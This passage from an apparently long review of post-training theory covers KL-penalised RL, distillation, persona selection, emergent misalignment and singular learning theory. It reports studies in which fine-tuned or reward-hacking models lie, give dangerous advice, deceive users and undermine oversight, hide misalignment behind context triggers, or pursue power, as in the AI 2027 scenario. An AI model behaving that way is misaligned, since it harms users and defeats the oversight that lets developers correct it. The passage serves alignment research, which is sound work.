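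Part of the old conclusion may still hold. Lambert points to *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which reports that many policies can solve a new task, and that RL on a model's own samples tends to find ones close to the original model in KL divergence, even with no penalty in the objective. The divergence measured on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its old ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is an observed tendency and doesn't replace $\pi^*$, because it comes with no $\beta$ to set and no formula for the policy that training will produce.

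### New theorems about SFT and DPO

Theorists kept working on DPO after most leading recipes dropped it. In June 2026, Lyu, Cai and colleagues published a theorem about SFT and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model learns to begin with a refusal, but if a response starts out harmful anyway, the model continues it much as it would have before safety training.

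Their main assumption is that language models predict each token with near certainty once a response is under way. Past some position $t_c$, the untrained model gives the next token in the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The argument then has three steps.

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the network's outputs barely alter the distribution. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at late positions is therefore small, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.
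2. The gradients of the SFT and DPO losses are sums of contributions from each position, so the early positions dominate.
3. An update that barely touches the late positions leaves the model nearly as sure of them as before, so the first two steps apply again to the next update, and so on for a fixed number of updates.

Under the theorem, the trained model's late-position probabilities stay within a chosen distance of the original's. The theorem also requires bounds on several derivatives and a cap on the learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows. This cap limits how far the parameters can move in total, so the theorem covers fairly gentle fine-tuning. The assumption of near-certainty is also stronger than the data support. On 256 harmful instructions with paired responses, two Llama models assigned much higher probabilities to tokens after the first few, but these probabilities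 levelled off far below 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that a probability of around 0.5 for one exact token is already high in ordinary prose, and they say their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption.

The theorem only partly covers the leading training recipes of mid-2026, because it applies to SFT but not to the RL and distillation stages that follow. But the first step of the proof doesn't use the training objective, as Lyu and colleagues note. RL and on-policy distillation also sum weighted gradients of token probabilities, so the same argument might extend to them if the weights stay bounded. The proof doesn't account for the model learning from its own text in those stages, or for that text changing as the model does.

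A theory from the previous month has the same structure. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study why later fine-tuning so easily undoes safety training. They define a model's alignment score as its probability of writing an acceptable response, and derive how one training step changes that score for any loss with a known gradient. They then insert the SFT gradient, which splits the change into a pull from the new data and a rebound from the model's existing state. Their main theorem is therefore about SFT. It also assumes that the way one training example influences the model's other outputs stays roughly stable, which earlier researchers had checked only for short SFT runs. Both papers introduce a specific training method only late in the derivation, so someone who wanted a version for distillation could keep the earlier steps.

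### Distillation as the same problem

The penalised objective equals a constant minus $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, so maximising it moves the model towards the target distribution $\pi^*$ by minimising reverse KL on text the model itself generates. On-policy distillation does the same with the teacher as the target. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) writes out the identity for RLVR with a penalty, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) bases a method for simulating RL on black-box agents on the equivalence that Korbak and colleagues published four years earlier. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that training on the per-token reverse KL to a teacher matched RL on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

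The translation also runs from distillation to RL. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from the distillation loss and introduce a reference model by adding and subtracting its log-probability. The result is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward that Rafailov and colleagues derived from a policy, with a teacher in the policy's place. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) states that a token-level version requires the teacher and the reference model to give positive probability to every token the student might write.

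With this reward, the disaster that Kwa and colleagues describe cannot happen in the distillation step. The average of $e^{r}$ over the reference model's responses is the sum of the teacher's probabilities, which is at most 1. The chance that the reward exceeds $t$ is therefore at most $e^{-t}$, so the tail is light for any teacher. This protects the student only from new errors of that kind. If the teacher learned to exploit a bad reward, the student's target includes the exploit.

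Yang and colleagues apply the old formula by giving the reward a weight $\lambda$ other than 1, which is equivalent to choosing $\beta = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the optimal student moves further from the reference model than the teacher did, in the same direction. In the two-response example, a teacher trained at $\beta = 1$ gives the better response a probability of 0.23, and a student with $\lambda = 2$ gives it 0.45, the same as direct RL at $\beta = 0.5$ would produce. When they merged several mathematics and coding specialists into a 4-billion-parameter model, theirs was the only method they tried whose student consistently beat every specialist. Using $\lambda$ above 1 would presumably also exaggerate any bad behavior the specialists had learned.

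Xiaomi's version of distillation, which adds a term for the outcome of the whole response, fits the old objective in another way. If that term is an ordinary reward $r$ with weight $\alpha$, the student maximises $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{teacher}})$. This is the RLHF objective with the teacher as the reference model and $\beta = 1/\alpha$, and its optimum is the teacher's distribution reweighted by $e^{\alpha r}$. The match is loose because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but theorists could apply results about penalised RL here by treating the teacher as the reference model.

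### Where the match is only approximate

The exact equivalence applies to whole responses, but engineers compare teacher and student one token at a time. The true gradient credits each token with its effect on its own comparison and all later ones. According to Yang and colleagues, common practice counts only the token's own comparison. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes this shortcut as treating the student's text as fixed while computing the gradient, and Fu, Huang and colleagues examine the resulting bias and variance. Both versions lead to the same result if the student can match its teacher perfectly, but otherwise they may produce different approximations of the teacher.

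With several teachers for the same prompt, even the ideal student differs depending on whether the teachers are averaged token by token or over whole responses. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the best student for whole responses. At each token, it multiplies the teachers' geometric average by a factor for how well they will agree afterwards (a ratio of what RL researchers call value functions). Suppose two teachers with equal weight both give tokens A and B a probability of 0.5. After A they agree completely. After B, one splits the next choice 0.9 to 0.1 and the other 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging token by token leaves A at 0.5, while the best student for whole responses gives it 0.625, which avoids some of the disagreement. Xiaomi avoids this problem by sending each prompt to a single teacher, but it remains for any loss that adds up several teachers on one prompt.

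The teacher's probabilities also have to be informative on the student's text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's response goes on. The identity still holds later in the response, but the reward in it becomes a poor guide. The identity also holds only for the reverse KL, so a method that uses the forward KL, as *Micius-Flash* does, can't be rewritten as penalised RL in this way.

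The largest gap concerns how the teachers were trained. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) proves that if a teacher exactly solves the penalised problem from the student's starting point, the first distillation step has the same direction as an RL step and differs only in length. In its experiments, the distillation gradients were about 60% as long as the RL ones. But many real teachers come from RLVR runs with no penalty, and no $\pi^*$ with a positive $\beta$ describes those runs. Their students still have a well-defined target, but at $\lambda = 1$ the reference model cancels out of the distillation loss, so the loss keeps the student near the pretrained model only to the extent that the teacher stayed near it. Korbak and colleagues' account of a prior updated on evidence then applies to the student only as far as it applies to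 the teacher.

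## Assistants as characters learned in pretraining

The account of fine-tuning as Bayesian inference relied on a penalty that many developers have since dropped, but a looser version of the idea doesn't need it. A network that has learned to predict human writing has also learned to imitate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in it. On this view, post-training mostly selects which of them answers the user. A theorist could then predict an assistant's behavior from the kind of character it plays, without knowing whether developers used PPO, DPO or distillation. This works only if most of the assistant's behavior comes from pretraining, and developers now do far more post-training than when the idea first circulated.

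### From "Simulators" to the persona selection model

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the idea in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay. janus argued that a network trained purely to predict text simulates characters, and that any goals in the text belong to those characters. The essay compared such a network to the laws of physics, which govern what happens next in any situation but favour no particular outcome. The network can continue a sermon as readily as a blackmail letter. janus argued that it is therefore not an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions, or a tool, which were the usual ways that writers on AI risk had pictured an advanced system.

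The following year, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could use such a predictor safely. They described a prompt as an observation that narrows down where a text could have come from, so a developer who wants good alignment research might supply the opening of a paper that a good researcher probably wrote. One danger is that the most likely author of a document that shows great capability might be a hostile AI, in which case an accurate predictor would write what that AI would write. They treated the claim that a model is still this kind of predictor after RLHF as a hypothesis that might be false.

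Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, named this line of thought and gathered the evidence for it. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, and don't claim the ideas are original. On their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of personas based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, called the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. They discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals as a reader might discuss those of a character in a novel, but they are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network that simulates it.

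To predict how a training example will change the Assistant, we can therefore ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show. For instance, when researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also started to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

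To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant is initially 90% likely to be a competent and honest programmer, 9% likely to be a careless one and 1% likely to be a malicious one. The chance that each would add an unrequested security hole to an answer is 0.1%, 20% and 80%, respectively. After one such answer, by Bayes' rule, the Assistant is 67% likely to be the careless programmer and 30% likely to be the malicious one. After five, it is 99% likely to be the malicious one. If the user had asked for vulnerable code, however, all three would probably have supplied it, so the answers would barely change the initial probabilities.

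Korbak and colleagues applied this same calculation to whole responses instead of characters. Marks and colleagues call the literal version the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Their own claim is weaker, and they state it without naming a loss function or algorithm, so its wording doesn't depend on the training recipe. How much behaviour it explains still does, because enough further training could produce behaviour that no character learned in pretraining would account for.

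### Emergent misalignment

The main test of the rule came before the theory had its name. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the Betley model's answers, which included praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

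The experiment included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because it trained the network to write exactly the same code as the original dataset. If only the content of the answers mattered, the two datasets would have had the same effect. The persona rule predicts a difference, since a helpful character would write insecure code for a teacher who wanted it. Developers have since turned this finding into a training technique called inoculation prompting.

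The misaligned answers were a minority. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A reader who applied Bayes' rule to 6,000 unrequested security holes would have no doubt left about the author's character. So fine-tuning either shifts the mixture of characters much less than Bayesian conditioning would, or settles on a character who behaves badly only some of the time.

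Later experiments clarify how general the effect is. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on the original secure and insecure datasets. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
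| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points, so comparing them only with the untouched models would overstate the effect on them.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and the researchers measured how much worse its completions were after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly worse in both of two training runs, and three more models were worse in one. The persona view gave no reason in advance to expect a threshold at that size, though someone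 who holds it could argue afterwards that large models simulate characters better.

It is unclear whether the theory would have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone saw it. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. In the invented example, if the careless programmer also left a hole in 80% of answers, no number of examples would raise the probability of the malicious one above 10%, and the rule would predict a sloppy assistant. A persona theorist could then have presented the absence of emergent misalignment as a success. A defender of the theory can reply that the answers in the dataset don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the model fills in a few missing lines and puts a vulnerability there every time. That is plausible, but people made the argument after they knew the result. The theory would have more trouble explaining the opposite results for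 the bird names and for the comparison between the insecure dataset and the teaching control.

### A feature for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the character inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then showed that it also appeared after training on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it cannot simply come from undoing that training.

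The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on GPT-4o's activity over pretraining text so that it would mostly pick up concepts learned during pretraining.

1. They ran GPT-4o on the test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked features by how much their average activity rose.
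2. They took the top 1,000 and artificially added each one to the activity of the original model, to see whether it began to give misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models, to see whether they recovered.
4. They looked up which pretraining documents activated those features most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other strong features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. These results are roughly what Marks and colleagues would expect if fine-tuning moves the Assistant towards characters the network had already learned.

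Wang and colleagues note that they compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, so the internal concepts had little opportunity to change. A full post-training run is longer and broader and might require different tools. Marks and colleagues add that researchers may find concepts carried over from pretraining easier to interpret than concepts a network builds later. If so, interpretability research will tend to find evidence for their theory whether or not the theory is complete.

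Some evidence doesn't depend on finding the right feature. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how badly a fine-tuned model would do on particular questions from the activity those questions produced in the pretrained model, before any harmful training. This suggests that pretraining helps determine where misalignment will appear, though it doesn't show that characters are the reason.

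### Complications for the single-character picture

Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues show that such repairs can leave misalignment that the standard questions don't reveal. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in the coding data, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control also looked aligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled a request for class materials.

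They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. The prediction rule can account for this if one asks what character would say $y$ in a context like $x$, rather than in general. But conditional personas make the theory less useful for safety, since a developer who has measured the Assistant's traits in ordinary conversation may not know its traits in other contexts.

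Costa and Vicente question whether a model keeps its full set of characters after harmful training. They had each model play 100 different personas and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each persona's repeated answers also became less consistent. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and in Qwen3-235B the internal activity for 1,000 personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards a darker character and damages the network's ability to tell characters apart. If so, reasoning about the new character as a coherent person will sometimes give wrong answers.

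The timing of misalignment also fits poorly with the usual explanation, which is that a malicious character makes the insecure answers more likely, so adopting it reduces the training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment appeared, and that stopping training at that point avoided it in most cases. One might expect both to happen together if the network learns the task by changing character. The internal change may come before misalignment shows up in tests, since Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-character feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their tests still showed no misalignment. But they varied the share of bad data, not the length of training.

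### Who has the goals

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They care most about goal-directed behaviour, meaning that a system has preferences about the future, reasons about the consequences of actions and acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. If all goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant, then aligning the system means giving one character safe intentions, and developers can draw on what they know about people and the pretraining text. If some of it comes from elsewhere in the network, the system could be dangerous even if developers understand the Assistant well.

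At one end of the range, the "operating system" view is that the network is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. Training may change the engine, for instance by adding something like a content filter, but never gives it goals of its own. At the other end, the "shoggoth" view is that the network itself has goals, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The name comes from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet memes show wearing a smiling mask.

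Between these, a network might develop a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, which Marks and colleagues call a router. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the system deceives the user although neither character lies. A router could also keep users talking by switching to whichever character they find most engaging, even if no character wants to keep them talking.

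In other possibilities, the human-like agency belongs to something other than the Assistant. A second character might be playing the Assistant for its own reasons, or the network might be writing a story in which a helpful AI later goes wrong, even though the Assistant doesn't plan to.

The observations that Marks and colleagues collected don't decide between these views. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a file of computer code, much as a purely pretrained model might. That counts somewhat against a hidden agent with stable aims. In another experiment, they wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 either one of its most preferred tasks or one of its least preferred, depending on a coin flip, and had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. In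 one version, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained network it was built from gave each result a probability of around 50% in most versions. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which counts against the strictest operating-system view. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters the network simulates.

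### What more training might do

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters. Networks that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore need a reason to think post-training affects a language model differently, and they give two.

Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. For example, a pretrained network can already write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most likely continuation, and post-training brings the ability out. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability.

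They also argue that reusing a character is the easiest way for the network to fit the post-training data. Simulating people with many different aims already requires general machinery for pursuing aims, and developers train assistants to behave as a knowledgeable, decent person might. Gradient descent probably tends to adapt existing machinery before it builds a replacement, much as evolution made wings, flippers and hands from the same forelimb bones.

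Marks and colleagues expect the argument from elicitation to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives the network more chances to learn things from scratch. They are less sure that the argument from reuse will weaken. It should hold as long as some character could plausibly produce the rewarded behavior, and might fail if developers trained a model to run hundreds of factories at once or to work directly with industrial sensor data. The training recipes of 2025 and 2026 have not obviously gone that far. The coding tasks in the MiMo-V2.6 run are long and include a lot of text from software tools, but human engineers do similar work and write about it at length. The theory also allows for new skills. For example, the network can learn that the Assistant knows one company's format for calling software tools, even though no character in the pretraining text knows it.

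They have not "intuitively found" that the model became a worse predictor during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. Their impression is some evidence, because they know their own systems well, but they did not back it with a measurement. They had also found the theory useful for years, and they work at a company that puts unusual effort into its assistant's character.

Others expect heavy reinforcement learning to weaken the assistant character. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this might happen once training for long tasks uses more computing power than pretraining. The fictional company's model begins as a simulator of authors, and early post-training gives it the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training on long tasks then weakens that identity. The model's concept of honesty shifts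 until it no longer interferes with finishing a task. The model at first acquires information and resources in order to be helpful, but repeated rewards make acquiring them an aim in itself. Its successors are driven mainly by aims such as writing code that works and gaining knowledge and power.

Kokotajlo thinks the Assistant itself changes until the distinction between the character and the network stops making sense. This is not quite the shoggoth view, because no separate agent forms behind the mask. In the evolutionary analogy, the limb is still there but has changed so much that knowing its ancestor no longer helps much.

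Some people who accept the persona account of supervised fine-tuning expect RL to depart from it more sharply. Imitating demonstrations makes some known characters more likely than others, but RL reinforces whatever behavior scores well, whether or not any character would behave that way. They point to reports that a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read under strong RL pressure, which would be odd if training only selected a more suitable character. They suspect that RL resembles persona selection only when it is weak, but nobody has located the point where this changes. The evidence about written reasoning is suggestive at best. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory implies readable reasoning, since a network may treat its reasoning text either as part of what the Assistant says or as working space.

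### Tests on heavily trained models

The standard experiments on emergent misalignment are much smaller than a modern RL run. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples in 43 steps, while a single step of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run used about 25,000 attempts. But the models in these experiments had usually already been through their developers' full post-training, so the results do show whether such models still generalise as the theory predicts.

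Schreiber and Goldstein tested DeepSeek-V3.1 both with and without its post-training. On their ten-point scale, insecure code made the pretrained version worse than secure code did by 1.3 and 2.3 points in two runs, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. For the post-trained version, the differences were 3.1 and 4.4 points. DeepSeek's post-training had therefore not removed the effect, and may have made it stronger. Across the study, models that started out more aligned tended to fall further. However, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which had extensive RL for reasoning, were not among the five models that showed the effect in at least one run. They also have well under 200 billion parameters, which could explain this equally well.

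Wang and colleagues produced the effect with reinforcement learning (RL) by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, even though a reward is only a number and contains no text by a malicious author to imitate. In its written reasoning, the model also began to mention other identities, such as a "bad boy persona". They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the network already has a representation of it. This is probably the best evidence that persona selection can happen under RL, though the model was rewarded for giving bad advice, which many characters in pretraining text also do.

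In real training recipes, rewards more often go wrong because a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users and undermined oversight more often, and the toxic-character feature became more active. Researchers at Anthropic got a clearer result in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues report that reward hacking in an RL setting close to the company's production training led to emergent misalignment, and that telling the model during training that such hacks were allowed substantially reduced the misalignment. The teaching control showed the same pattern for supervised fine-tuning.

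Good behaviour may spread in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that directly rewarding beneficial traits in RL improves behaviour in other domains and under adversarial prompts. We would expect this result if the reward strengthens a character, but it is weak evidence about the effects of rewards that no character would naturally pursue.

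*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how 57 persona attributes change a model's answers on three tasks, before and after further training. The characters learned in pretraining evidently did not disappear, since the effects generally kept their direction and their average size after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times that in the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task.

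*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are much less sensitive to persona prompts than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. RLVR may fix one character so firmly that a prompt can't change it, which would be compatible with the view of Marks and colleagues. Or the behaviour RLVR rewards may depend less on any character, which would support their critics. The paper treats resistance to persona prompts and skill at role-play as separate properties, and measuring resistance can't settle which explanation is right.

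### What would show the theory failing

The most direct test would repeat the insecure-code experiment, with both controls, on checkpoints saved at intervals during one long RL run. The theory predicts that training on unrequested vulnerabilities will keep producing broader misalignment than training on requested ones, because unrequested vulnerabilities imply a different character. If this difference shrank steadily over the run while the model could still write both kinds of code, the character would be losing its influence on how the model generalises. The DeepSeek comparison is a version of this test with only two points and no teaching control.

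Another test would use a reward that no character has a reason to pursue, such as an arbitrary quirk in a checker. A network that only adapts characters should learn the quirk as an odd habit. If the network began to look for scoring rules in unrelated tasks and to satisfy them at the expense of honesty, helpfulness and everything else the Assistant seemed to care about, a description of the Assistant would no longer predict the network's behaviour. Researchers would still have to rule out that the network had adopted the character of someone who games every system, since fiction about AI contains many such characters.

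Researchers need a separate test for routing, because the characters in the Olympics example behave honestly. They could train a classifier on the network's internal activity to recognise when a character is lying, then apply it to a model that was trained to withhold information. If the model reliably deceived users while the classifier detected no lying character, the model would have an aim that belongs to none of its personas. An audit that checked only for dishonest traits would miss that aim.

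If Kokotajlo is right, the change will be gradual, and the most informative checkpoints will come from late in the largest training runs, which outsiders rarely get to see.

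## General theories of how networks learn

The persona account works only while pretraining supplies most of an assistant's behaviour, and heavier post-training may change that. A theory could avoid this risk by assuming less about training. Every training recipe since 2022 has adjusted a neural network's weights by gradient descent, so a result about what gradient descent tends to find should still apply after the next change. Researchers are looking for such results in two programmes, singular learning theory and learning mechanics. Singular learning theory comes from Bayesian statistics and predicts which of several possible solutions a network will favour after a given amount of data. Learning mechanics is a recent name for a looser body of work aimed at predicting measurable quantities in training, much as physicists predict the motion of objects. Researchers developed most of this work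 for networks that learn from a fixed dataset, but a growing share of post-training doesn't use one.

### Accuracy against simplicity

Two sets of weights can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently on a new kind of prompt. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing alone therefore can't establish that a widely used system is safe. The paper uses singular learning theory to explain which set of weights training is likely to find.

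The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades. It describes an ideal learner that gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let $\ell_n(w)$ be the average loss of weights $w$ on $n$ samples, and $\varphi(w)$ their prior probability density. The learner's probability for a region $U$ of possible weights is then proportional to

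$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\, \varphi(w)\, dw$$

The free energy of the region is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. If $u$ is the best setting in the region, Watanabe's formula for large $n$ is

$$F_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u) \log n$$

The first term counts errors and grows in proportion to the number of samples. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the region shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable range is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the acceptable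 range is ten times wider. After $n$ samples, the learner can barely distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than $1/n$. The volume of weights that remain plausible is therefore about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$.

In a classical statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. A neural network's $\lambda$ can be far lower, because many changes to its weights leave its output the same. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives this as the reason networks with billions of parameters overfit less than classical formulas predict.

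Suppose a shortcut gives the intended answer except on a rare kind of prompt, and those failures raise its average loss by 0.001. The intended solution makes no such errors but needs more precisely set weights, so its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The shortcut has the lower free energy as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{10}{0.001} = 10{,}000$$

which holds until $n$ reaches about 117,000. The switch is abrupt. Leaving out the smaller terms in the formula, the learner favours the shortcut by about 440 to 1 at 110,000 samples, and the intended solution by about 2,000 to 1 at 125,000.

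Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine that developers have written thousands of pages of specifications that together pick out one ideal way of behaving. Even if that behaviour has the lowest loss, the specifications probably leave room for simpler strategies that comply on most training inputs. Enough data would remove this problem if the intended behaviour really does have the lowest loss, but nobody knows how much a real model would need. If the training signal contains an exploitable error, more data makes the model more likely to learn to exploit it.

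The formula describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with gradient descent, which follows one path through the space of weights and never compares whole regions by volume. Hoogland acknowledges this. He treats the Bayesian learner as a model of gradient descent, derives predictions from it, and checks them on trained networks. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2025 with small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks, with a higher $\lambda$. This order fits the formula. In this case, though, the simpler solution was the one most people would want, so a preference for simplicity can help or hurt depending on the alternatives.

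### Data as the variable that persists

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also claim that most alignment methods work by shaping training data. Instruction tuning uses example tasks with good answers, RLHF uses human preferences, and other methods use written principles. All of them change the effective distribution of the model's training data. This changes the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights), which affects the internal structures that form during training and therefore how the model behaves on new inputs. Hoogland adds that alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. He gives the example of RLHF and RLVR, which use the same method with different sources of reward. Asked why data should matter more than other factors, he said that the same architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained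 on the same data often learn very similar representations.

If this is right, theorists don't need to follow every change in training methods. They could study how patterns in data become structures in a network, and apply the results to whatever methods developers use next.

How much this helps depends on what counts as data. *Select and Improve* (2026) sets out the objectives of SFT and RL side by side, and training maximises each:

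$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log \pi(y \mid x) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

In SFT, engineers supply both the prompts $x$ and the responses $y$. In RL, they supply the prompts and the reward $R$, and the model writes the responses. On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher. If rewards and teachers count as part of the "effective" data, the word "data" covers almost everything engineers decide in post-training, and the claim that data matters most is nearly true by definition. If data means only text that engineers choose, the claim is wrong about RL. For example, whether Xiaomi's coding models learned to suppress error messages depended on how their solutions were graded.

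Hoogland's two reasons also don't quite address the question, because they compare architectures, whereas the yearly changes have been to training methods. *PerMix-RLVR* reports that models trained with checkers respond less to persona prompts than models trained by imitation, which suggests that the training method has effects of its own.

A more moderate version of the claim looks right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) used a simplified setting to study how the outcome of RLVR depends on what the base model already tends to write, how fine-grained the reward is, how varied the prompts are, and how large the model is. Success depended on whether the base model already gave enough probability to the desired behaviour. That probability comes mostly from pretraining data, which developers have changed less radically than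 the later training stages.

### When the model writes its own training data

Watanabe's basic results assume that samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that RL breaks this assumption, because the model's actions determine what data it learns from next. They describe this as a further challenge that any foundational theory must meet.

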